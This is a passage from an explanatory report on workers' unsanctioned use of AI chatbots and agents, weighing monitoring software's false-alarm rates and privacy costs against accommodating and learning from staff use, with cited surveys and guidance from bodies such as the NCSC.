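False alarms are another difficulty, because most conversations contain nothing sensitive. At the rate LayerX found, about 65 in every 1,000 do. Software that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones would flag about 59 sensitive conversations and 47 harmless ones per 1,000, so 44% of the alerts would concern people who had done nothing wrong. These accuracy rates are hypothetical, but any software that wrongly flags even a small share of a large number of harmless chats has the same problem. A company that warned every flagged worker would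 soon lose their goodwill.

Monitoring also collects personal data about workers. People ask chatbots about their health, debts and managers, and some do so from a personal account on a work laptop. An employer that records the text of those chats to protect other sensitive data could create a new store of it. The employer becomes the controller of that information, with the same duties under data protection law that it has towards its customers.

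How intrusive monitoring is depends on what the employer records. An employer that only wants to know which chatbot to buy can count each department's visits to AI sites without recording individual logins or the text of chats.

Monitoring may also discourage AI use that the employer wants, as it did among the freelancers in Almog's experiment, or lead staff to use personal accounts instead. An employer could reduce these effects by letting only a small security team read chats, and only after an alert, provided that staff believed the employer would keep to those rules.

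### Control or accommodation

One argument for control is that unapproved AI use puts people at risk without their consent. A worker who pastes a customer list into a chatbot saves an hour, but the customers bear much of the risk. The argument is especially strong in government, where people often can't withhold their data or switch to another provider. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that 27% of government professionals use AI tools their organisation hasn't sanctioned, and calls for a governance response. Waiting to see how staff use AI agents could also be harmful, since one wrongly granted permission can expose a whole mailbox.

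Security companies that make this case tend to leave out how control affects the workforce. DigitalXRAID, for instance, presents the visibility gap as "good news" because software can close it. Besides buying the software, an employer needs someone to investigate the alerts, including the false ones, and staff who feel watched may stop telling the security team about tools and mistakes. Losing those reports is particularly serious for leaks through phones and home computers, which an employer is unlikely to learn about any other way.

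People who prefer accommodation argue that employers can learn from unapproved use. Staff have already tried the tools on their own work, often at their own expense, so their choices give a purchasing department information it would struggle to get from a sales demonstration. Heaton advises employers to ask staff "what are you using, and what does it save you", without punishing anyone, and to use the answers as a specification for the approved tool. This argument is supported by the NCSC's guidance on shadow IT, which describes such use as rarely malicious and normally a result of employees struggling to do a task with the tools they have.

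The NCSC wrote that staff are likely to keep adopting new services where security policies cannot meet business needs. Heaton applies this to every workplace, saying that staff go around the policy because it stops them doing their jobs and "no approved alternative exists". But Microsoft's respondents cited familiarity more often than the lack of an approved option, so a chatbot may be popular mainly because people already have an account.

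Accommodating unapproved use also has drawbacks. Workers can judge whether a tool saves them time, but usually not how the company behind it stores data or how well it protects a connection to their mailbox. An employer that learns from unapproved use does so after the data has left the company. It also has to pay for licences and assessments, and the benefits are less certain than enthusiasts suggest. Danish workers reported saving time, and 85% of chatbot users spent at least some of that time on other tasks, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. Those records don't measure output or quality, so they don't rule out gains to employers in either.

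The two camps' positions overlap. DNV argues for giving people easy but "controlled, monitored" access to AI. The NCSC wants employers to set firm limits and staff to feel able to discuss the tools they use. Both positions allow an employer to approve a popular chatbot while blocking an agent that requests access to the whole mailbox.

Deterring the use of unapproved tools conflicts most directly with finding out about it when a worker admits to having used one. Disciplining that worker may deter others, but it also discourages them from answering the next survey honestly. An amnesty gets better answers but seems unfair to colleagues who followed the rules and worked more slowly. An employer could offer the amnesty for a fixed period and limit it to the choice of tool. A worker who reported using a personal chatbot would then face no penalty, but one who knowingly uploaded health records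 still could. The employer would have to announce those terms before asking, and would still have to notify the regulator of any reportable breach that the answers revealed.
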